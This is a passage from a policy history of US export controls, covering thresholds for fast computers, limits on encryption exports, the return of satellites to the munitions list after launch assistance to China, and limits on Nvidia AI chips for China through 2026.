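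The Commerce Department had not done a formal study of foreign supply. It told GAO that the letter was not the only reason for the review, because most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. But Commerce and Defense officials who prepared the report confirmed that the letter started the process.

American firms lost few sales under the old threshold. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15. Six of those were for sales to China. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The industry seems to have been more concerned about future sales, since its representatives described China as the important long-term market.

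### Clusters and the limits of controlling single machines

A buyer could also get around the thresholds by linking ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on a single problem. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, because they covered single machines and the threshold was only 28,000 MTOPS. A month later the government raised the threshold to 85,000.

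A cluster was not always as good as a single fast computer. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, for example, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American manufacturers' machines, and it advised against using clusters as a reason to decontrol every class of fast computer.

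Other officials disagreed. Some in the Defense Department thought that countries such as China could already build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, while the department's intelligence agency thought that these countries still faced serious obstacles. The State Department accepted that the justification for the 2002 increase had gaps, but argued that the vast majority of military calculations ran well enough on clusters. It noted that two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, were moving to clusters themselves.

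GAO's position was hard to defend fully, because it had called the controls ineffective in 2000 and then objected in 2002 that the government had not justified loosening them. GAO replied that clusters still required time and effort from their users, and that a higher threshold removed this burden. This is a reasonable argument for some control, but much weaker than the one GAO made in 1998, when it found few foreign suppliers and did not yet have evidence of clusters at such speeds.

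### How much came from lobbying and how much from technology

The civilian threshold rose about 15-fold in two and a half years, partly because chips became faster and partly because officials began to treat larger machines as too common to control. In July 1999 they set the threshold at 12,300 MTOPS, just above the expected speed of a computer with eight Pentium III chips. In January 2002 they set it at 190,000 MTOPS, the approximate speed of a server with 32 Itanium chips. Faster chips account for a factor of about four, and the change from eight processors to 32 accounts for the other factor of four.

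If officials had continued to base the threshold on eight processors, it would have been about 47,000 MTOPS in 2002. An increase of that size was hard to avoid, because a single Itanium chip by then scored 6,500 MTOPS, almost as much as the civilian threshold of 1996. The rest of the increase was based on an industry sales forecast that proved wrong. Counted in doublings, faster chips thus explain about half of the loosening after 1999, and the industry's claims explain much of the other half.

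The best defence of the higher threshold is that a buyer could have exceeded a limit of 47,000 by assembling a cluster from parts. But the government did not use clusters to justify the increase, and it never showed that they could do the particular military work that worried its own specialists. The industry had a good technical case for regular increases, but lobbying probably made the last one larger and earlier than the evidence supported.

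### The measure that Congress fixed in law

The 1998 act did little to keep the thresholds low, but it kept the control regime in place. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending controls on computer speed, because no meaningful standard remained, but that the act obliged him to keep them. That December the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar members drop the MTOPS limit. The United States refused, partly because the act required it to use MTOPS, and asked the other members to raise the limit to 190,000 MTOPS instead. They agreed in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Their shared limit had been 28,000 until then, so for most of 2002 American exporters could sell faster computers without a licence than their foreign competitors.

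In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the act's computer provisions. By then few people in government or industry defended MTOPS as a measure of speed. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data moved through the rest of the machine. The controls had become partly entrenched, because a law written to catch sales to weapons laboratories now kept in use a measure that the agencies using it considered obsolete.

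In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a replacement for MTOPS, adjusted peak performance. It measures how fast a computer can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). In January 2006 the United States still had to put the new measure into its own regulations, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought Congress might have to approve it because the 1998 act used MTOPS. The State Department had told GAO in 2002 that a similar measure would have the same problems as MTOPS and would favour some manufacturers over others. The new measure also rated one machine at a time, so a buyer could still link several computers that each fell below the threshold.

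## Encryption software exports, 1992 to 2000

While the Commerce Department was raising its limits on fast computers, American software firms were fighting a separate limit on exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Searching for a 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long as searching for a 40-bit key.

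In 1992 the government began to let firms export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single check. Later it let firms export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials to obtain a user's key or unscrambled data. By 2000 it had dropped the limit on key length for almost all private buyers.

| Date | What firms could export without an individual licence | Main condition |
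|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One government check of each product |
| 30 December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys | A plan to introduce key recovery, with renewal every six months |
| 22 September 1998 | Any key length, for banks in listed countries | One technical review |
| 31 December 1998 | 56-bit keys for most buyers; any length for foreign subsidiaries of American firms and for insurers, health users and online merchants in listed countries | One technical review |
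| 14 January 2000 | Any key length for private buyers; retail products for governments too | Review of most products, and reports on some sales |
| 19 October 2000 | Almost any product, for any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries | Product details sent to the government by the time of export |

### From munition to 40-bit allowance

Until 1983 the State Department regulated all encryption exports as munitions and required an individual licence for each one. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, explains why exporters preferred the Commerce Department's rules. The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on an application and could refuse it on very general grounds, and the exporter could not challenge the refusal in court. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider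 whether comparable products were available abroad. It also reviewed each product only once.

The government moved control of some products to the Commerce Department during the following decade. It started with those that only confirmed a user's identity or detected changes to data, since they did not hide messages from American intelligence. It also exempted products designed only for banking, whatever their key length, because it wanted the world's financial system to be secure.

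The 40-bit allowance came from a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department set out the detailed conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

A 40-bit key soon offered little protection. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find one in eight days. The next January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in the same time with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

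### The officials' case for delay

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and make foreign messages harder to read, but they wanted to slow that change. They also learned from licence applications how new products worked, which gave them a chance to influence the designs. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that the controls also protected American citizens at home and abroad.

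The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption. American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had looked for such foreign products and found none. Built-in encryption mattered more to intelligence than separate security programs, which were less convenient and less often used.

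Critics of the controls cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But the company had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures. The National Research Council examined some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses in the products. One British product accepted a single-character key. However, the council doubted that comparable American products were any better.

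American export rules could not stop major powers from writing their own encryption. Encryption was also uncommon in the United States, where no law restricted its use, so some foreigners would have done without it even if there had been no controls. The council thought that the controls and a general lack of interest in security had probably both held back its use, but it could not separate the two effects. The officials' claim that the controls gained them time is therefore credible, but this evidence does not show how much.

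The delay also weakened security within the United States. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but the version that anyone could download had to meet the export limit of 40 bits. Most American users chose the download because it was easier to get.

The council recommended relaxing the controls but keeping some of them, to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. It wanted the government to make 56-bit products easy to export at once and to raise the limit periodically as technology improved. In return, firms would give the government confidential technical details of their products. The council did not make 56-bit exports depend on key recovery. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing the classified evidence.

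### The key-recovery bargain of 1996

The administration accepted the 56-bit limit but attached the condition that the council had left out. In August 1995 it had already proposed easing exports of 64-bit software if an approved party held the keys. In November 1996, *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) and an accompanying memorandum moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. But the order denied exporters one of that list's main advantages, because the Commerce Secretary could consider whether similar products were available abroad but did not have to grant a licence on that basis (White House, 1996). Under the memorandum, officials were to return encryption to the munitions list, where the law allowed, if Congress passed a new export statute that was too weak to maintain adequate controls.

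The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) set out the terms of the bargain in a 1996 rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control*. A firm that wanted to export a 56-bit product first had to submit it for review, along with a plan, including specific milestones, to make or sell products with key recovery. Every six months the bureau checked the firm's progress and decided whether to renew its permission, which would end in any case on 31 December 1998. After that, the firm could still support its existing customers and, with a licence, sell them reasonable additional quantities.

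If a German engineering company bought an American e-mail program with key recovery, an agent approved by the American government would hold the keys, or other information that could unlock the company's messages. Officials with legal authority could read those messages without the company's cooperation or knowledge. The software firm would get a larger export market in return for building an enforcement tool into its product. Chipmakers would make a similar exchange if location verification became a condition for exporting AI chips.

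### Why the bargain failed

The German company had little reason to buy such a program. It might value a spare key in case an employee lost one, but it did not need a system that let American officials read its messages in secret. Civil-liberties groups objected that key recovery weakened privacy and security. The 1996 rule also implied that demand was uncertain, since it gave firms credit for steps to reflect "potential customer demand" for key recovery.

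The company could also buy a foreign product without key recovery. The most common 56-bit method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government had adopted in 1977. By December 1997, Trusted Information Systems had found it in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. Many of the foreign products may have been poor, like those in the National Research Council's sample, but key recovery gave their makers an advantage that American firms could not remove by improving their software.

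Even if every American firm had complied, software would have been much harder to contain than computers. An inspector could visit a Chinese institute to see whether an American computer was still there. But a disk with an encryption program on it looked like any other disk, and anyone abroad who got one copy could make unlimited copies at almost no cost. The National Research Council noted that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were also the least likely to respect copyright.

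Firms also had legal ways around the controls. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add encryption and sell the program from its own country. RSA Data Security, an American encryption firm, announced that it would help fund work by Chinese government scientists on new encryption software.

The rules on printed code show how awkward the controls had become. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a disk needed a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration kept this distinction in 1996, although a foreign reader could scan or type the printed programs into a computer, and it reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

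The bureau received 45 sets of comments on the 1996 rule. Some firms complained about the six-monthly reviews, and others said the key-recovery standards were too bureaucratic or that Commerce took longer than the State Department had. But the paperwork was probably a minor obstacle. The bureau estimated that a firm would spend 40 hours on its plan and eight on each progress report, far less than it would spend developing a product that customers might refuse to buy.

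### The machine that broke a 56-bit key

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, showed that 56-bit keys were weak too. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours and won a contest run by RSA Data Security's research arm. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days. The EFF wanted to disprove official claims that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months.

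The machine tried 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about nine and a half days, and trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds. It found the right 56-bit key after trying only a quarter of them, which was lucky. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives its average time as 4.5 days.

DES still gave some protection against mass surveillance, because a machine that needed several days per key could not read thousands of messages at once. It gave much less protection to a company with one valuable secret and a rival willing to spend $250,000. The result also made the government's bargain less attractive, because a small charity could break the products that the government let firms export.

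### Who wanted the controls gone

Software firms had the most direct financial interest. About half of American information technology sales went to foreign customers, and a firm that wanted to offer strong encryption at home had to maintain a second, weaker version for export. Banks wanted to protect their own and their customers' communications. Comments on the January 2000 rule, published by the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), came from IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard, Citigroup and Americans for Computer Privacy, among others.

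Civil-liberties groups objected to the controls on principle and challenged them in court. According to the publisher O'Reilly, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sponsored a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption research on the Internet. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, but the court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The lawsuit still threatened the controls in a way that lobbying could not, because a final defeat for the government would have taken part of the decision about exports away from the executive.

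The coalition also had support in Congress. Tech Monitor reported that a subcommittee chaired by Senator Conrad Burns was due to begin hearings in June 1996 on the National Research Council's study. Members of both parties sponsored bills to relax the controls, but none became law.

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies opposed them. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI and the Justice Department worried that criminals could use encryption to hide evidence. These agencies had a strong position inside the government. When control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, for example, the Justice Department gained a formal role in reviewing licence applications.

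### The easing of 1998 and the release of January 2000

The government gave way first to large, organised groups of users. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (22 September 1998) let banks in listed countries buy products of any key length without a key-recovery plan from the seller. The bureau's second rule of that title (31 December 1998) abolished the plans and six-monthly reviews on the day the two-year permission was due to expire. It also freed most 56-bit products and gave insurers, health users and online merchants access to longer keys.

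These exceptions were open to any exporter whose product passed review, so they look more like erosion than capture. But they favoured buyers with influence. Under the exception for online shops, a shop could use strong encryption to take a customer's order, but not for general messaging or messages between customers.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced these separate permissions on 14 January. Firms could now sell products of any key length to private buyers in almost every country, starting 30 days after they submitted a complete request for review, unless the bureau told them otherwise. Programmers could post free source code on the Internet without review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address, and they did not have to check who downloaded it.

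The January 2000 release went well beyond what the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed in December 1998, when they lifted controls on mass-market products only up to 64 bits, according to USIA (2000), the American government's overseas information service. Competition with European firms had a clearer effect later in 2000, when the European Union eased encryption exports among 23 countries. The United States responded in October with similar terms so that its firms would not be at a disadvantage, according to the rule in the Federal Register.

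Several controls remained after October 2000. American firms still could not use the new permissions to sell to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. They needed a licence to sell non-retail products to governments outside the European Union and the eight other favoured countries. The October easing also excluded code-breaking products. For many other products, firms still had to submit technical details and report some of their sales, so officials kept much of their ability to monitor new encryption after they had stopped trying to limit its strength.

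## Commercial satellites, 1992 to 2014

The Clinton administration took commercial communications satellites off the munitions list in November 1996, weeks before it did the same for encryption. The Commerce Department kept control of encryption exports, but control of satellite exports returned to the State Department in March 1999, after newspapers reported that two American companies had helped China find out why its rockets were failing. The State Department kept that control until 2014 because Congress had written the change into a statute.

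| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Communications satellites without any of nine sensitive features move to Commerce | State Department |
| November 1996 | Other commercial communications satellites follow | President |
| March 1999 | All satellites on Commerce's list return to State | Congress |
| January 2013 | The President may move satellites again, but exports to China are illegal | Congress |
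| 2014 | Many satellites and parts move to Commerce | State and Commerce Departments |

### Why the companies preferred the Commerce Department

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-built satellites. A 1989 agreement limited China to nine such launches through 1994, and a 1995 agreement allowed up to 11 more to high orbit. Each export needed a licence and, after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, a presidential waiver of sanctions. In *China* (2003), a history of the policy written for Congress, Kan counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects by 1998.

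After the 1992 transfer, the companies soon learned how much the choice of department mattered. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The State Department argued that the sanctions blocked all satellite exports to China, while Commerce argued that they blocked none. The chairman of Martin Marietta wrote to the Vice President to complain, and the chief executive of Hughes asked President Clinton to review the policy. In November Clinton accepted a compromise under which two satellites on Commerce's list could go to China and five on State's list could not. Two months later his administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions.

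In October 1995 the Secretary of State decided to keep control of the satellites still under his department, but Clinton overruled him in March 1996. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* attributes the move chiefly to commercial reasons. As with encryption, only Commerce worked to a deadline. Commerce also weighed trade alongside security, while State looked mainly at security and foreign policy and had fewer staff for the work.

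### The failed launches and the American help

Failed launches of China's Long March rockets destroyed three American-built satellites in little more than three years. Explosions in December 1992 and January 1995 each destroyed a satellite made by Hughes. In February 1996 a third rocket crashed into a village, destroying a satellite made by Loral.

Hughes investigated the 1995 explosion together with Chinese engineers. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had shown the engineers serious flaws in their calculations of the forces on the nose cone that covers the satellite. The Commerce Department had licensed the satellite, and one of its licensing officers cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting Defense or State. Defense had not monitored the launch, because it sent monitors only when the State Department had issued the licence.

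After the 1996 explosion, Chinese engineers blamed a bad solder joint in the rocket's guidance system. Insurers wanted an outside opinion, so Loral led a committee of satellite companies, including Hughes, that reviewed the Chinese findings. The committee met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral believed it did not need a licence for this work. On 7 May the committee's draft report went to everyone who had attended, including the Chinese participants. Three days later, Loral's head of export controls told the committee's chairman not to send it to China.

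Advice about a satellite launcher can also help a missile designer. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in satellite launchers and long-range missiles and found that six were the same and four were similar. Only the warhead was unique to missiles. After October 1996 China reported 28 successful launches in a row, and many in Washington suspected that American advice had worked.

The evidence of military damage is weaker. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information could improve China's present and future missiles. The commander of American forces in the Pacific said any transfers had improved them "only incrementally".

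### How the scandal became a statute

The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of both companies in September 1997, and the New York Times revealed it in April 1998. The newspaper also reported that Clinton had approved the export of another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, that February. His national security adviser had told him that the Justice Department feared an approval would harm any prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had given the Democratic National Committee $1.5 million, according to Senator Arlen Specter, and critics alleged that the money had bought the approval.

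The head of the Justice Department's campaign-finance task force reportedly found no evidence of this. In an internal memo in the summer of 1998, he wrote that the matter probably did not deserve an investigation, but he recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegation involved the President. The press disclosed the memo only in 2000, long after Congress had acted.

On 20 May 1998, within seven weeks of the first newspaper report, the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China and 414 to 7 to bar Americans from investigating Chinese launch failures. The Senate's bill contained neither measure. In September negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ban on exports to China and agreed to return commercial satellites to the munitions list. Commerce officials had warned of a veto, but Clinton signed the defence act for fiscal 1999 on 17 October. Arms Control Today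 reports that he accepted it because the negotiators had weakened the satellite provisions.

The Cox Committee's findings came too late to cause the change. The House had created the committee only in June, and its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December. The committee released a public version in May 1999. The report concluded that Hughes and Loral had broken the law and made Chinese rockets more reliable. It also covered exports of fast computers and the suspected theft of nuclear weapon designs. The report's bipartisan support still made the new statute harder to attack.

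The Hughes case gave Congress a better reason than the Loral case to move satellites back to the State Department. Loral's review took place before the 1996 transfer to Commerce took effect, so State's control had not prevented it, whereas Commerce had approved the Hughes report on its own. By 1998, however, the administration already required State Department licences for investigations of failed launches and Defense Department monitors for satellites that Commerce licensed, which closed the gaps the Hughes case had exposed.

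*Public Law 105-261* made both safeguards compulsory and required exporters to pay for the monitors. Launches in NATO countries and by other major allies were exempt from these rules, but the satellites still returned to the munitions list. A French buyer of an American satellite faced arms-export rules because of what had happened in China.

Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement with the State Department in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. The Justice Department had ended its criminal investigation in January 2002 without bringing charges.

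### Why only Congress could undo it

A president can normally decide whether a civilian item with military uses belongs on State's list or Commerce's. For the 1996 transfer, Clinton only had to approve a memo and have the two departments issue new regulations. But the 1998 statute put satellites on the munitions list "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to the Defense and State Departments' *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), space items were the only civilian goods with military uses that the law required the government to treat as arms. The satellite provisions gave the President no power comparable to the one in the computer provisions Congress had passed a year earlier, which let him raise the notice level after a waiting period.

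Clinton's staff looked for a way around the statute and reportedly drafted an order that would have kept a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal State's decisions. In December 1998 the chairmen of six congressional committees warned the President not to violate the law. The plan that the State Department submitted the next month let Commerce comment on applications but not block or appeal a decision.

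Repeal needed a majority in both chambers and, in practice, the consent of several committees. In 2001 Representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher proposed to return satellites to Commerce, except those going to China for launch. The House International Relations Committee agreed by voice vote. The Armed Services Committee removed the proposal in March 2002, and the full House never voted on the bill. Repeal was also hard to defend because it would benefit a small industry whose two best-known firms had just been under criminal investigation, and opponents could say it would help China's missile program.

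### What the controls cost American firms

In 2001 the Satellite Industry Association told members of Congress that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. It said California alone had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs. The percentages are based on few orders, 19 out of about 25 in 1997 and 13 out of about 29 in 2000. Three customers could have changed the 2000 share by ten percentage points. The association also started from the year when the American share was highest.

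The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) cites the bureau's 2007 study, which found that the American share of world revenue from making satellites fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. The study estimated that the arms-export rules caused an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

These figures cannot form a single series because the association counted orders for one type of satellite, while the bureau measured revenue from satellite manufacturing generally. A satellite ordered in 1998 might not produce revenue until 2000 or 2001, depending on whether analysts record a sale as the work proceeds or at delivery. If they change that rule mid-series, the American share can rise or fall without any customer changing supplier.

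The collapse of the telecommunications boom further complicates the comparison. Worldwide commercial launches fell from 40 in 1998 to 16 in 2001, and Boeing reported that the industry had too much capacity by 2002. The slump could have lowered the American share as well as total sales if American firms relied more than European ones on the private companies that stopped buying. But the fall in orders by 2000 came before the worst of the slump, which somewhat supports the industry's case.

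The companies also lost sales because of other American policies. In February 1999, three weeks before satellite licensing returned to the State Department, the administration refused to let Hughes export a satellite for a $450 million project in Asia because it feared that the Chinese army would use it. In September 2001, new sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan effectively stopped satellite exports to China for two years. Kan explains that the sanctions had this effect because the State Department treated satellites as missile technology, on the grounds that satellite parts appear on the international list of such technology. Commerce had argued in 1993 that similar sanctions did not cover satellites, so this loss may partly reflect the return of licensing to State.

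GAO found in 2001 that State and Commerce took similar times to review licences, which weakens the industry's suggestion that delay was to blame. The statute probably reduced American firms' sales somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in their market share.

In 2002 Loral found a possible way to keep a Chinese customer. It bought half of a satellite it was building for a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state firm, and arranged for an American-based company to launch it. Kan notes that Loral might not need an export licence if it kept control and leased out the use of the satellite. The customer would then get the service without importing the hardware, as Chinese companies do when they rent AI chips abroad.

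### Satellites designed without American parts

The munitions rules gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid even small American components. For example, a French company building a $200 million satellite for an Indonesian customer would need American permission to deliver the whole satellite if it contained a $50,000 American part. If that permission came late, the company might miss its launch date. Paying twice as much for a European part would make sense, because the extra $50,000 is small compared with the cost of a delay.

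Under Commerce's rules, the French company would normally need an American licence only if controlled American parts made up at least 25 per cent of the satellite's value. The State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), had no such threshold. Foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free".

Smaller suppliers were especially exposed to lost sales, because a foreign manufacturer could replace an American connector or sensor more easily than a whole American satellite. Their losses are hard to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organisations connected with the space industry in 2012 and 2013, and only 995 had used the export-control system for space products in the previous few years. Some of the rest may have had nothing to sell abroad, and some may have avoided exporting because of the rules. The bureau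 also found that many respondents did not understand the regulations.

Most of this control had little effect on what allies received. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without further conditions and 4 per cent with some. Only 0.3 per cent, about six licences, were refused or returned for lack of information. But a foreign designer choosing parts could not know how long approval would take, or whether the United States would later allow the satellite to go to another country.

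The Departments of Defense and State concluded that the export controls could harm American security. When foreign manufacturers stopped buying American parts, American officials learned less about which space systems other countries were building. The manufacturers also had more reason to develop their own suppliers, so controls meant to protect an American lead helped create competitors. The two departments did not estimate how many foreign suppliers would have emerged without the controls.

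### The way back to Commerce

Congress began to reconsider in the defence act for fiscal 2010, when it asked the two departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. In an interim report in May 2011, the departments said the risk of removing communications satellites was manageable. In their final report, in April 2012, they also recommended removing less capable imaging satellites and many parts. They wanted to keep spy satellites, the most capable imaging satellites and help with foreign launches under the stricter rules.

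Soon afterwards the House passed a defence bill with a reform provision, although The Space Review reported that some people remained sceptical after earlier failures. The earlier proposal had also left satellites sent to China for launch under the State Department, so concessions on China alone do not explain why this attempt succeeded. The Defense Department's support probably made the difference, because it was hard for members of Congress to oppose the change on security grounds when the Pentagon had recommended it.

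The defence act for fiscal 2013 let the President decide again which export control list satellites belonged on. *Space Export Controls Update* (Wolf, 2014) reports that the act also barred exports of satellites and related items on Commerce's list to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The Commerce and State departments proposed new rules in May 2013 and issued them a year later. Most took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after satellites had returned to the munitions list. The State Department (2014) left its rule open to further revision because the limits for imaging satellites still needed work.

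In the 2013 act, Congress reversed the choice it made in 1998, when its negotiators rejected a ban on exports to China and tightened the rules for almost everyone. The act allowed looser rules for most buyers but banned exports to China. The two departments had pointed out that the Tiananmen sanctions would not stop China from buying satellite parts once those parts were no longer munitions.

The departments also planned to withhold the 25 per cent allowance from countries under an American arms embargo. A European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would need an American licence to go to China, which officials would normally refuse. European manufacturers that wanted Chinese customers or launches therefore still had reason to design satellites without American parts.

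## AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The executive branch wrote the limits on AI chips for China, so it could change them quickly, whereas American satellites stayed under arms-export rules for 15 years because Congress had written that requirement into a statute. In 2025 the executive branch stopped sales of one Nvidia chip in April, agreed to allow them again in July, and in December offered China another chip with almost seven times the processing power of the first. Few of the newly permitted chips reached China, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies there from buying them.

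| Date | American decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that both calculate and exchange data above set speeds | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Data-exchange limit dropped, limit on performance density added | A800 and H800 need a licence; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
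| July–August 2025 | Licences promised, reportedly for 15% of revenue | Few H20 sales |
| December 2025 | H200 allowed in return for a 25% share | Nvidia and AMD apply for licences |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | 879,868 chips approved by 11 May, few shipped |

### One chip under two sets of limits

AI companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, so they need chips that calculate quickly and exchange results quickly. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule also covered some chipmaking equipment and computers that contain such chips. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most licence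 applications, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16). It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then introduced the A800 for China, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence. Nvidia also slowed the data exchange of the newer H800, so they could buy that chip too, even though it scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

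The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says BIS dropped the limit on data exchange that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. The new rule kept the 2022 performance threshold and took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the National Law Review. With a score of 4,992, the A800 now required a licence, however slowly it exchanged data.

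The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Export Compliance Daily reports that the rule covered any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a manufacturer divided the A800, which has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0, into three smaller chips, each scoring 1,664. None would reach 4,800, but a buyer could link them to recover most of the original speed. Each would have the same density as the A800, so all three would need a licence.

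BIS also set a lower band for chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the band. Nvidia had based it on the same large design as the H800 and disabled many of the processing units, which lowered the score without reducing the area. BIS no longer limited data exchange, so the H20 could exchange data more than twice as fast as the A800.

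| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Density | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Licence for China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No, until April 2025 |

Nvidia legally designed chips to fit the limits, just as Japanese motorcycle makers had shrunk their engines to 699 cubic centimetres to avoid an American tariff. Companies can design products to fit any precise threshold. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but exporters would not know in advance what they could sell.

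### The H20 ban and its reversal

The 2023 limits did not cover how fast a chip reads from its own memory. That speed matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip rereads the model's stored values many times as it produces an answer. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, which calculated much faster but which China could not buy. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them.

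In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. The administration had not first published a new threshold. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

The administration changed its mind within about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August news organisations reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. BIS never published a regulation requiring the payment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales, arguing that selling China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

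The payment gave the American government a financial interest in approving sales. On a $10,000 chip, the government would receive $1,500 only if it granted the licence. The payment did not address the security objection, because taking a share of the price does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese military laboratory.

### The lobbying over chip sales

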